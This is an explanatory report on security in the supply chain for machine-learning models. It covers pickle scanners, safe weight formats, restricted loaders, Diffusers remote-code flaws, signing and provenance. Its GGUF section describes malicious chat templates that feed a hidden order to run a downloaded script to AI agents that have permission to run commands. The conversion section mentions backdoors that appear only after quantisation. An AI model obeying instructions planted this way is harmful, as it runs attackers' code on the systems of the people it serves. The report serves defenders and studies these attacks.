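How many legitimate models such a rule would block depends on the function. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports that the MalHug search of Hugging Face found exec only 27 times in pickle files, so refusing it would affect very few legitimate users. The search found getattr 3,775 times, and the team saw no malicious use of it, so refusing getattr would block many legitimate models for little apparent benefit.

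A pickle file can also alter state that its later instructions depend on, as in the attack on Python's function registry. In this case DITTO, the scanner from Qin and colleagues, marks the function as unresolved and passes it on for closer analysis. This caution leads to false alarms. Of DITTO's 20 false alarms, 13 came from files where the analysis lacked the context to establish that the behaviour was harmless.

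Another option is to watch what a program does when it runs. Cohen argued that this can't separate viruses from legitimate programs without error either. His example was a compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is legitimate but meets his definition of a virus. Evans is more hopeful about tools that disrupt malicious actions as they occur, and sees no theoretical reason why they couldn't be perfect. The two views are compatible, because a rule such as "no network connections while a model loads" can be enforced without prediction or judgement about intent, but somebody has to choose rules that stop attacks without stopping legitimate models. Restricted loaders apply such rules to the functions a pickle file may use.

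### Reading a file as every loader does

A scanner can miss instructions in a file, even in a format it supports, if it reads the file differently from the program that loads it. For example, one may use an archive's index to find its contents, while the other reads the archive from the beginning. If the index and the contents disagree, the scanner may approve data that the loader never uses and miss the instructions that the loader runs.

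Developers can fix any single mismatch between a scanner and a loader, but to remove them all, the scanner would have to match every loader that might open the file, including old versions and their ways of handling damaged files. A company can at least find out which loaders it has installed. A hub doesn't know what software its visitors use, so its "safe" label is reliable only if the file is safe in every loader they might use.

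Even DITTO, which unpacks the file with the real loader, has to choose the right loader. By default, it chooses by file extension. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this can make it overlook an unusual format or choose the wrong loader, and they let users specify the loader. This assumes that users know how they will load the model, which is reasonable for an engineer but not for a hub. Using the real loader also exposes the scanner to any memory errors in that loader's parser, so the scan should run on an isolated machine.

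### Attackers who test first

Anyone can download PickleScan, ModelScan or Fickling and use it to test a file before publishing. Attackers can test the hub's closed-source scanners as researchers do, by uploading a file and checking the badges. Cohen recognised in 1984 that an attacker who knows a detector's threshold can make a virus that stays within it.

A scanner's measured miss rate is a poor guide to the risk when attackers can test files against the scanner before publishing them. Suppose a scanner misses 1% of malicious files, and an attacker prepares 100 versions of one. If each version had an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The attacker would then publish only that version. In practice, the chance might be much lower because the versions would resemble one another. But an attacker who works out why a version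 failed can do much better than one who tries versions at random.

Defenders can make an attacker's advance testing less useful. They can keep some detection rules private, though outsiders then can't check those rules for mistakes. They can combine different scanners, in line with Cohen's advice to use a varied set of defences. They can also rescan stored files after each scanner update, because the attacker could only test against the versions available at the time.

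### When malicious files are rare

Even a scanner that catches every malicious file can produce mostly false alarms if such files are rare enough. Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models among the 705,991 they analysed, or about 129 per million. Of these malicious models, 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. The team excluded models with restricted access. Some later accounts give the number searched as about 760,000, which is the number listed on the hub and would lower the rate to about 120 per million.

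The share of alerts that are real is:

malicious files caught ÷ (malicious files caught + harmless files flagged)

The table applies this to a million files, 129 of them malicious, and assumes the scanner catches all 129. The two false-positive rates come from tests by Qin and colleagues.

| False-positive rate | Real alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (DITTO) | 129 | about 7,000 | 1.8% |
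| 25.1% (PickleScan) | 129 | about 251,000 | 0.05% |

If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each alert, DITTO's alerts would take almost 1,200 hours to review. The same scanner looks far better on its benchmark, where about 93% of its alerts are real, because one file in 11 is malicious there, compared with only about one in 7,800 in the MalHug search.

For half of its alerts to be real, a scanner must flag no more than about one in 7,800 harmless files. The benchmark's 959 harmless files are too few to show that a scanner is this accurate. DITTO flagged none of them when run with one language model, but a scanner with a true false-positive rate of 0.3% would have about a 6% chance of doing the same. That scanner would raise about 3,000 false alarms per million files.

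These calculations carry rates from one set of files to another, which is only valid if the sets are similar. In several ways they are not:

- **Harmless files.** The 25.1% rate comes from files that were not typical of uploads to the hub. Among popular files with a valid scan result, Hugging Face's version of PickleScan labelled only 0.24% "unsafe", though not one of those alerts was real.
- **File types.** MalHug's count covers models in all formats, while the error rates are for pickle files. Among the roughly 363,000 pickle-based models in the MalHug data, 76 were malicious, or about 210 per million. At a false-positive rate of 0.7%, about 2.9% of alerts would be real.
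- **Malicious files.** Zhao and colleagues looked for malicious behaviour only in files that their first filter had flagged, so they may have missed others. On the other hand, some of the 91 were researchers' harmless demonstrations. The malicious uploads they found date from March 2022 to June 2024, and the rate may have changed since.

Even if malicious pickle models were ten times as common as MalHug found, only about 23% of alerts would be real at the 0.7% rate. The calculation assumes that the scanner misses nothing, which is unlikely against attackers who have tested their files first.

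### What scanning is good for

A hub can't reasonably remove thousands of legitimate models to catch about a hundred malicious ones, but it can prioritize some alerts over others. Apart from getattr, Zhao and colleagues list six suspicious functions or groups of functions in pickle files, such as exec and calls that run system commands. These appeared only 78 times, close to the number of malicious pickle models. The match is partly due to the method, since the team examined only flagged files, and one file can use several of the functions. Still, a reviewer should check files that use these six before the thousands that use getattr.

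False alarms also come in groups. Many YOLO models, for example, use getattr in the same harmless way. Once a reviewer has understood one, a rule that checks both the function and its arguments can clear the others.

Some scanners are fast enough to run on every file. At the speeds Qin and colleagues measured on a laptop, PickleScan would take about 57 hours to scan a million files one after another, and DITTO would take about 49 days. A hub could use a fast scanner to block known attacks immediately, then send unclear cases to a slower tool or a person.

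False alarms are less of a problem for a company that takes in 200 models a year. At a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, it would see one or two, and it could choose other models instead of investigating. At 25.1%, it would see about 50, which is probably too many to refuse without review.

A clean scan means only that the file contains no attack the scanner recognises. Scanning stops many careless attackers who reuse old code, but it gives little protection against one who ran the same scanner before uploading.

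## Do safer file formats close the gap?

A scanner has to work out whether the function calls in a pickle file are harmless. Safetensors avoids this problem because the format cannot express function calls. Users who still need pickle can use a restricted loader, which refuses any function outside an approved list. Both approaches make loading a model's weights much safer, but neither covers the configuration, Python files and chat template that come with them.

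### Inside a safetensors file

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file consists of eight bytes that give the length of a header, then the header, then the numbers. The header is written in JSON, a common notation for structured data, and lists the name, number type, shape and position of every array. The table shows a complete file for one array, "w", with two rows and three columns.

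| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | The number 64, which is the length of the header |
| 8–71 | The header: "w" contains 32-bit numbers, has the shape 2 × 3 and occupies bytes 0 to 24 of the data; spaces fill the remainder |
| 72–95 | The six numbers, four bytes each |

The loader reads the length and the header, then checks that the description is consistent. Six numbers of four bytes each take 24 bytes, which matches the range given for "w". The loader then makes those bytes available as an array under that name.

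The file never determines which functions run. The loader accepts only number types from a short fixed list. Array names are only labels, so an array named "exec" loads as an ordinary array with that name. The header can also contain notes, which the loader returns as plain text. A bug in the parser could still do harm, but there is little to parse, and Kellas and colleagues describe the format as secure after independent audits.

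Loading a pickle file can rebuild a whole model object, but a safetensors file holds only the model's weights, so the model's structure still has to come from an installed library or from Python files in the repository.

### How much pickle remains

Pickle is becoming less common in new repositories. Qin and colleagues found pickle-based files in 929 of 10,023 repositories (9.3%), counting only those created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Those 929 repositories held 9,544 pickle-based files. Their publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular model had 7.2 million downloads a month.

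Pickle use looks more common when older models are included. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues counted 16,661 repositories of any age with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, and 44.9% contained pickle models. About 21% contained only pickle models, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded.

The difference is more likely to come from the age of the models than from the studies' methods. Publishers of new models tend to choose safetensors or GGUF, while people keep downloading old models in the format their publishers first used. Kellas and colleagues identified formats by file extension, while Qin and colleagues checked doubtful files. This could explain part of the difference, but probably little of it, because only 580 of the 10,125 files that Qin and colleagues suspected turned out not to need pickle.

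Many repositories offer a model in both pickle and safetensors formats. Kellas and colleagues attribute 1.7 billion monthly downloads to these repositories and over 400 million to those with pickle alone. Publishers who convert a model often keep the pickle file for older software. The download counts don't show which file people opened. The Transformers library loads the safetensors file, but another program may still load the pickle file.

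### PyTorch's weights-only loading

PyTorch introduced weights-only loading in version 1.13 and has since made it the default. This mode replaces Python's pickle machine with a restricted one. When an instruction in the file tries to import a function or class, the restricted machine checks the name against a list of those that PyTorch's developers consider safe. If the name isn't on the list, loading stops with an error and the function never runs. A file that needs only PyTorch's own functions for rebuilding arrays loads as usual.

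Kellas and colleagues tested how often the list covers what models need. They traced the imports in 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle models. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one model needed a function or class outside the list. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Only 36 different functions and classes were missing, and many came from well-known libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

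A user can add names to the list but has to judge whether each one is safe. Turning the restriction off is easier, and some libraries do this automatically. Flair, a library for analysing text, turns it off in its own loading function because its models need names that PyTorch doesn't allow. One of those models, which identifies people and places in English text, has been downloaded over a million times. Anyone who follows its instructions loads it with ordinary pickle, even in the latest version of PyTorch. According to Pradhan and colleagues, models from FastAI and from Ultralytics, the company behind YOLO, also require users to turn the restriction off.

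### PickleBall and its allowlists

PyTorch's list is the same for every model. PickleBall, a tool that Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate list for each library by working out what that library's models can legitimately contain:

1. The user supplies the library's source code and the name of the model's class.
2. PickleBall reads the source without running it. It records the types of the class's attributes, then the types of their attributes, and so on.
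3. It adds the functions that the library needs to rebuild objects of those types.
4. When the user loads a model, a replacement for Python's pickle module enforces the resulting list.

For the tensor described earlier, whose class specifies a function that reads weights from a file, the list would need to include the tensor's class, that function and the class of the model that contains the tensor. A file that called exec would fail to load, even if its publisher presented it as an ordinary model from the same library.

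In a test on 252 harmless models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for research, PickleBall refused every malicious model and loaded 201 of the harmless ones (79.8%). Loading took about 2.6% longer than usual. Of the 51 harmless models it refused, 36 were versions of YOLO. Qin and colleagues attribute these refusals to custom or potentially harmful functions such as getattr. Scanners struggle with these models for the same reason.

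When both were tested on the same collection, PyTorch's loader accepted 22% fewer harmless models than PickleBall did. PickleBall's refusal rate of 20.2% can't be compared directly with the 15.4% for PyTorch's loader because the figures come from different samples. The first is a share of individual models, and the second is a share of repositories with at least one problem.

PickleBall's perfect score on malicious models is weaker evidence of how it would handle an attacker who knows which functions a list permits. Such an attacker can call only those functions but could try to combine them into something harmful. A longer list gives the attacker more functions to combine. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that permitted functions could be combined this way and claim only that PickleBall makes attacks harder.

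Pradhan and colleagues left PickleBall out of their tests because they say its policies must be specified by hand. According to the instructions they quote, the user only has to provide the location of the source code and the name of the class. That is little work for a company that uses a handful of libraries, but it would be much harder for a hub, which receives models from thousands of publishers and often can't tell which version of which library produced them.

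### An approved name with altered code behind it

PyTorch's loader checks the name of a function or class but not the code that the name refers to on the user's machine. It therefore stopped only 39 of 1,000 files in the altered-package attack by Pradhan and colleagues, who changed the OrderedDict class to run text from the model file as code. They believe this attack was the first to get past weights-only loading.

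Unlike the team's other two attacks, this one works with the loader's default settings. But the victim has to install the attacker's package before loading the model, and an attacker whose package is installed can usually do the damage with the package alone. The model file mainly helps hide the attack. A reviewer who looked only at the package would find a class able to run code but no commands to steal or delete anything, because those are in the model.

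It is hard to say how many users would install such a package. Pradhan and colleagues found a requirements.txt file, the usual list of packages to install, in 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories, or about 1%. A user would probably not find a request to install packages strange, but such requests are rare enough that a company could review each one.

PyTorch's developers could add a check for altered classes, as Pradhan and colleagues did in an experimental patch. But that check would run in the same Python installation that the attacker has changed, so a more thorough malicious package could disable it. Controlling which packages reach the machine is the stronger defence.

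### Diffusers and the misplaced check

The trust_remote_code setting is supposed to stop Python files in a repository from running without the user's permission. In *FaceHugger*, a report for the security company Zafran, Zaban and Shani (2026) showed that Diffusers could run such files with the setting off. Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, and has about 7 million downloads a month.

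The library loaded a model in two stages. First, a download function fetched the configuration and checked for signs of custom code. If it found any and the user had not turned on trust_remote_code, it stopped with an error. Otherwise it fetched the remaining files. Second, a loading function reread the configuration from disk, determined which Python file to use and imported it.

The only check was in the download function. Any code that the loading function could find but the download function could not would therefore run without permission. Zaban and Shani describe five ways to bring this about, under three entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities:

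| Entry | Why the check missed the code |
|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | When the user had not specified a custom file, the loading function still built a file name from the empty setting and ran any file with that name. The check did not look for such a file. |
| CVE-2026-45804 | The attacker changed the configuration after the check but before the library fetched the remaining files. |
| CVE-2026-44513 (three variants) | The code came from a second repository that the check did not examine, or the model was already in a local folder, so the download function never ran. |

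The first flaw was the easiest to exploit because the attacker only had to add a file with the right name to a repository. That file could also return a working model, so the user would notice nothing wrong.

To exploit the second flaw, an attacker had to change the configuration between the two requests, which were about 0.3 seconds apart in Zafran's tests. If 10,000 people a day downloaded a popular model for the first time, spread evenly over the day, an average of 10,000 ÷ 86,400 × 0.3, or about 0.035, would be between requests at any moment. The attacker would therefore have to change the configuration about 29 times to catch one person. The attacker would also have to reverse each change quickly, because the check would stop anyone who started a download while the change was in place. Specifying an exact commit prevents this attack, because both requests then fetch the same version.

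The local-folder variants cause the most trouble for careful organisations. A company might copy a model to its own disk to examine the files before use, but loading that copy bypassed the check.

None of these attacks involves the weights, so they would work even if all the weights were stored in safetensors. The fix put the check in the step that imports the code. *CVE-2026-44513*, an entry in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, gives the same cause for the three variants it covers.

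Zaban and Shani reported the first two flaws on 19 March 2026, and version 0.38.0 fixed all the flaws about six weeks later. They date the release to 30 April, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* gives 1 May. Users who updated promptly were protected before the full account appeared on 27 July.

Zaban and Shani also found a related flaw in Transformers, which affects users who have turned on trust_remote_code. Some of its loading functions can fetch the Python file from a different commit than the one they started with. The publisher of a trusted repository could briefly add malicious code, and a user who had reviewed the earlier version would run the new one. Transformers prints a warning about the new file but runs it anyway. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw.

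### The GGUF campaign of November 2026

Like safetensors, GGUF stores weights without executable instructions, but each file can also carry a chat template. On 26 November 2026, a researcher at the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, including the two models mentioned earlier that had a trojan attached. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes two separate operations. The download figures below come from ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

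| Account | Models | Downloads by 27 November | Effect of the template | What the victim had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | The model began each answer with a command that unpacked and started a trojan stored in the model file | Paste the command into PowerShell, a Windows command tool |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | If the user's message contained "What is", the model received a false order to download and run a script | Connect the model to an AI agent with permission to run commands |

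A sandbox for templates would not have helped. Programs such as llama.cpp evaluate chat templates in a restricted engine without Python, so a template can't call functions that run commands. But these templates only added text to the conversation, as every chat template does, and the user or the agent had to run the command. The added text didn't appear in the chat window, so to the user, the model would have seemed to suggest the command on its own.

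The attacker behind the Mir2k models also exploited a gap in the GGUF format. The start of each file lists where every array begins and how large it is. Software that loads the model ignores anything after the last array, so the attacker could append a complete Windows program without affecting the model. In one file, the attacker compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for. According to ThreatRoundup, neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners raised an alert on the live files. Safetensors doesn't have this gap. Düzgün points out that its loader rejects a file unless the arrays fill it exactly.

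The Mir2k account prepared the attack over several days. On 22 November, it created 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models people expected to appear soon. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the account uploaded its two real models on 22 and 24 November. Their templates were still clean, so a reviewer who checked only those would have passed the models. On 26 November, the account replaced both templates twice. The first replacement looked for the model file in one folder, and the second searched the user's whole profile.

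All five repositories were still online when Düzgün published on 27 November. Faisal reported the next day that Hugging Face had disabled them, and KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed this through the hub's API on 29 November. 黃's Hong Kong news report, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, dates the complete removal to 29 November and gives a final count of 2,807 downloads. Hugging Face may have removed the repositories over two days, but these accounts aren't enough to confirm it.

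Removal from the hub did not delete copies elsewhere. On 29 November, KIberblick found one of the timdedid models still available from Ollama, another service that distributes models for local use, where it showed 173 downloads. Its SHA-256 hash matched that of the malicious file, so KIberblick could identify it without downloading it. Removal also did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

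The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title overstates the known harm. Düzgün acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. Loading the files did nothing by itself, and nobody has reported how many users pasted the command or had an agent that obeyed the false instruction.

Faisal reports that the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, so the five malicious ones are also a very small share, about 22 per million. This is a minimum, because the scan could find only the kinds of attack it looked for.

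Chat templates are easier to check than weights because they are short and people can read them. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* counted over 180,000 quantized models (models with weights rounded to save space) on Hugging Face in January 2026. About 88% were in GGUF, and around 2,600 of the models had distinct chat templates, which is few enough for a hub to review. Pillar Security argues that the main obstacle is that people don't yet treat templates as security-relevant code.

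Users can also avoid the embedded template. ThreatRoundup recommends that companies supply a template they have reviewed themselves, which llama.cpp allows. Malspark offers a free tool, gguf-radar, that looks for suspicious templates and for data after the last array. It can then rebuild a clean file with the same weights.

### Conversion to safetensors

An organisation that has a pickle model can convert it to safetensors and use only the converted file. Conversion requires opening the pickle file, which runs any malicious call in it. The organisation should therefore convert the model on an isolated machine with no credentials, or use weights-only loading if the model permits it. The table shows what happens to each part of a repository if the organisation converts the weights and copies everything else.

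| In the original repository | After conversion |
|---|---|
| Function calls in the weights file | Gone |
| Data attached after the weights | Gone, because the converter copies only the arrays |
| Other pickle files, such as saved training settings | Still there, and still dangerous to open |
| Python files for a custom architecture | Still there, and still run if the user allows remote code |
| Configuration | Still there, and can still trigger flaws in the loading library |
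| Chat template | Still there, usually as a separate text file |
| Behaviour the model has learned, including any backdoor | Unchanged, because the numbers are the same |

The last row holds only if the conversion preserves the weights exactly. Conversion to GGUF often rounds them to make the file smaller. An attacker can train a model whose backdoor appears only after this rounding, so tests on the original model would miss it.

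Deleting the old pickle file is as important as converting the weights to a safer format, because a program that tries pickle first can still load it. The organisation can also remove Python files that an installed library makes redundant and replace the chat template with a reviewed one.

Converting a model file changes its hash, so the publisher's signature no longer matches it. If a third party did the conversion, as is common with GGUF models, the user has to trust that party as well as the original publisher.

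## What do signatures and provenance records prove?

Reviewing a model protects a company only if the next download brings the same files. Hashes, signatures and provenance records address this problem. Provenance is a verifiable record of who made an artefact, from what and by which process. These tools extend existing trust from a reviewed copy to later copies, or from a known publisher to its files, but they don't examine what a file does.

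### Pinning a model after review

Suppose the engineer's team reviews the researcher's legal model and approves it. The loading library fetches the newest version by default, so the team may be running something different next week. To prevent this, the team pins the model by specifying in its code the exact commit to load. Git computes a commit's identifier by hashing the files and their history, so in practice nobody can change the files and keep the identifier. A name like "main" doesn't work as a pin, because the publisher can move it to a newer commit. The team can also record each file's SHA-256 hash and check it after every download. Hugging Face made the same kind of comparison on its own packages after the July 2026 intrusion.

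The table shows what the pin and the recorded hashes do if something changes after the review.

| Later event | Effect on the team |
|---|---|
| The publisher uploads new weights or a new chat template | None, because the team still loads the reviewed files |
| An attacker steals the publisher's access key and uploads a malicious version | None, unless the attacker also deletes the old version, in which case loading fails |
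| A mirror serves an altered copy | The file's hash doesn't match the recorded one, so the team can reject it |
| The publisher deletes the account and an attacker registers the same name | Loading fails, because the attacker's repository has no such commit |
| A script in the reviewed repository downloads a program from another website, and somebody changes that program | The changed program runs |

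The pin gives no protection if the first version is malicious and the review misses it, because the hash matches on every download and every machine loads the attack. A team that had pinned one of the GGUF models with an attached trojan, for example, would have received the trojan each time.

A pin also applies only to files the loader fetches at the pinned commit, and the flaw that Zaban and Shani found in Transformers can let in a Python file from another commit. Pinning keeps out the publisher's corrections as well as any attacks, so the team has to review and pin again for each update.

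### Abandoned publisher names

Many programs identify a model only by its name on the hub, which consists of the publisher's account name and the model's title. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research group, showed that when a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the account name and upload a model under the old title.

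Downloads fail between the deletion and the new registration, which may alert users. But if the publisher first transferred its models to another account, as might happen when one company buys another, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so downloads keep working and users get no such warning. Once an attacker registers the old name and uploads a model there, the redirect stops and programs that still use the old name receive the attacker's model.

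Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services whose catalogues include models from Hugging Face. In both catalogues, they found models whose publishers no longer existed. They registered one of these publishers' names from each catalogue and uploaded a model with code that connected back to their servers. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the environments that ran them. On Vertex AI, this was a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Azure, they obtained the permissions of the endpoint, the service that answers requests to the model.

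Vertex AI had shown a green check mark beside the model, which meant Google had verified that it could run on the service, but not who controlled its name. After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose publishers had disappeared and blocking their deployment. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim.

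Pinning the commit would have stopped the substitution in all these cases, because the attacker could serve that commit under the reclaimed name only by uploading the original files unchanged.

### One signature for many files

Pinning works for a version that somebody has reviewed. When a new version comes out, the team needs another way to learn the correct hashes, and a list beside the files doesn't help if an attacker can change both. With signatures, the team obtains the publisher's public key once and can then use it to check every later version.

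A model consists of many files, so signing only the weights would leave the rest open to change. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The signing program computes a hash of every file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the manifest and signature go into a separate file, which the publisher can store beside the model without altering the model.

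If an attacker replaces only the chat template, its hash no longer matches the manifest and the check fails. The single manifest also prevents an attacker from combining an old configuration with new weights. If each file had its own signature, every signature would be valid even though the publisher never released that combination.

A valid OMS signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this set of files, but not who that person is. OMS accepts self-signed certificates and plain keys, which anyone can create in seconds, so the team has to find out whose key it is by other means. The signature also doesn't show that the files are the latest version. An attacker who controls a mirror could serve an old release with a known flaw, and its signature would still be valid.

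### An identity and a public log

Publishers lose keys, and thieves steal them. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys by tying each signature to an account that the signer already has, for example with Google or GitHub. Sigstore's *Security model* describes the process, which would work as follows for the researcher with the legal model:

1. The signing program creates a new pair of keys in memory, and the researcher logs in to the account.
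2. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks proof of the login and issues a certificate that links the public key to the account. The certificate is valid only for a short time, and Fulcio publishes it in a log.
3. The program signs the model's manifest and can then discard the private key.
4. The program sends the hash, signature and certificate to Rekor, a second public log, which adds the time.

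The engineer can check later that the signature is genuine and was made while the certificate was valid. Sigstore's *Threat Model* states that this guarantees the signer successfully logged in with the researcher's identity at that time. The signer could still be a thief who had the researcher's password, and the signature doesn't show that the researcher was entitled to sign this model or that the model is safe.

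The engineer also has to decide in advance whose signature to accept. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore requires the engineer to specify the expected identity and the service that confirmed it. If a program accepted any valid signature, an attacker could sign a malicious model using a free email account.

Users who do not know the right identity can record the one on the first release they see and check later releases for changes. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* gives the example of a package that has always come from the account "pypa/sampleproject". If a new release comes from "pypa/evil-sampleproject", or has no signature, software can detect the difference automatically. As with a pinned hash, this fails if the first release was already the attacker's.

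Anyone who checks the logs can see misuse. Nobody can change or remove an entry without leaving evidence, and an entry proves that data existed before a certain time. If a thief signs a model with the researcher's account, the researcher can find an entry for a signature they never made. Even an attacker who took over Fulcio and could issue certificates for any identity would have to put them in the public log, because verifying programs reject certificates that are not in it.

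But someone has to check the logs, because Fulcio doesn't monitor its own for certificates that account holders never requested. Sigstore warns that misbehaviour may go unnoticed if no outsiders watch the logs. A log entry also can't help someone who loads the malicious model before the researcher notices.

### Records of how a file was made

A signature on a finished file doesn't show how the file was built. An attestation, a signed statement about an artefact, can record which build system produced the file, from which source and with which settings. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specification grades these records by how hard they are to forge. The levels below come from SLSA's Build track.

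| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | None | None |
| Build L1 | A record of the build exists, though it may be incomplete or unsigned | Prevents mistakes, but is trivial to forge |
| Build L2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Prevents tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | The platform also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing secrets away from the steps that a project defines | Prevents tampering during the build |

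At level L2 or L3, the record ties a package to its source code, so a reviewer who has read the code knows that the package came from it. The specification doesn't cover code quality or organisations that publish malicious software on purpose, although users might expect it to. A package's level also doesn't cover the packages it depends on.

These levels were written for ordinary software, where a build turns source code into a package. The closest equivalent for a model is a training run, and a similar record could identify the training code, data and starting model. Outsiders would find that record harder to check. They can often rebuild a small software package and compare the result, but repeating a large training run is expensive and usually doesn't produce identical weights. Even an accurate record would not show whether data from a known source contained poisoned examples.

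### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics distributes the Python library for its YOLO models through PyPI. In December 2024, an attacker got malicious code into four versions of the library. According to Socket, a software security company, the code mined cryptocurrency. Checks on model files would have missed it, because the code was in the library that loads and runs the models.

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) found that the attacker had used two methods. For versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, the attacker tampered with the project's GitHub build cache, which stores files for reuse in later builds. The project's own release process then packed the malicious code into the library and published it with valid attestations. For versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, the attacker used a PyPI access token that the project had not revoked. These versions had no attestations, and nothing in the source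 repository corresponded to them.

A program that accepted only releases with an attestation from the project's usual process would have rejected 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 but installed 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. A user who had pinned an earlier version by hash would have received none of the four.

### TanStack, May 2026

A larger attack in 2026 exploited the same weakness. TanStack is a collection of libraries for web applications, which its developers distribute through npm, the main package index for JavaScript. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), which reports on the maintainers' postmortem. The malware stole credentials and spread to more than 170 packages, including some under the names of the AI company Mistral and the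 automation company UiPath.

SLSA (2026) explains how the malicious versions came to carry valid attestations:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. A misconfigured automatic check ran the proposed code with the rights of the trusted repository.
2. That code put malicious files in a cache that the release process later used.
3. When the release process ran, the malicious files took its login token from memory and used it to publish packages directly to npm.

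The attestations named the correct repository, release process and build platform, so a user who checked all three would have accepted the packages. The records were accurate, but the attacker's code was running inside the build they described.

According to SLSA, npm's built-in provenance reaches only Build L2, though several reports said that the packages had Build L3 attestations. L2 doesn't require builds to be isolated from one another. Under L3, a build must not be able to plant false entries in another build's cache or reach the platform's signing secrets, and the attack depended on both. The people behind SLSA have an interest in showing that their higher level would have worked, but the cache requirement does rule out the attacker's method.

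Build L3 would still not have fixed the misconfigured check that let the attacker in, and according to SLSA, attackers can use the same mistake to steal publishing credentials. Projects on GitHub currently reach L3 by calling a shared release process that somebody else maintains. Users then have to trust whoever controls the shared process instead of each developer's own release process.

The clearest warning was that both runs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failure". The release process's own tests had found a problem, but the packages were still published with the stolen token. SLSA says an alert for packages published during failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes, although the usual verification tools don't check whether a run failed.

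### The case for provenance

After the Ultralytics attack, the company's chief executive, Glenn Jocher, said that the attacker appeared to have bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, which helped build the signing system, replied that the attacker had not bypassed it. Socket reports that he pointed out that the release process had produced valid attestations and PyPI had verified them. The attestations gave investigators a signed timestamp and an exact reference to the source code, which supported the theory that the attacker had tampered with the cache.

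According to PyPI's account, the attestations on the first two malicious versions meant that the project's release process had published them, so the malicious code was either in the source repository or had entered during the build. Investigators could set aside a stolen PyPI token as the explanation. The later two versions had no attestations, which pointed to a stolen token. The project therefore had to fix both problems, because fixing only the first would have left the attacker able to publish again.

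Woodruff and PyPI were defending a system they had helped to create, but this is good evidence that attestations speed up an investigation, and weaker evidence that they protect users. Anyone who installed version 8.3.41 on the day of its release ran the attacker's code, regardless of what investigators learned later. PyPI expects attestations to protect users better once installation tools record where a package should come from and detect when that record is missing. Such tools would reject packages published with a stolen token, as the later Ultralytics releases were, but they would not reject the TanStack packages.

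Independent rebuilding could catch some of the rest. Another organisation builds the package from the same source on its own machines and compares the results. A poisoned cache affects only the original build, so the packages would differ. This requires a build that gives identical results each time, and it doesn't help if the malicious code is in the source.

### Lists of components

Once investigators identify a malicious release, every company that might have installed it has to find out whether it did. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software, and a version for AI also covers items such as models, datasets and licences. A company with accurate SBOMs could have searched them for Ultralytics 8.3.41 instead of inspecting each machine.

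A software bill of materials (SBOM) proves little by itself, because its author may have omitted something or made a mistake. Signing it shows who is responsible for it and that nobody has changed it since. The SLSA documentation compares an SBOM to the ingredients label on food, and SLSA build records to the hygiene rules and tamper-proof seals that make the label believable.

Governments have begun to set out what these lists should contain. On 12 May 2026, the G7's cybersecurity agencies published minimum elements for AI systems, in seven groups according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. These add to the minimum elements for software in general (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026), which the US agency CISA and its partners updated in July with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The G7 guidance is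 voluntary but may help companies meet some obligations under the EU AI Act, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

Public models often come without the information needed to fill in such a list. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined lists generated from Hugging Face repositories. All had the complete required structure, but AI-specific details, such as a model's limitations and a meaningful description, were often thin or missing. A program that checks only for the required fields would therefore pass a list that contains very little information for a security team.

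### Adoption by 2026

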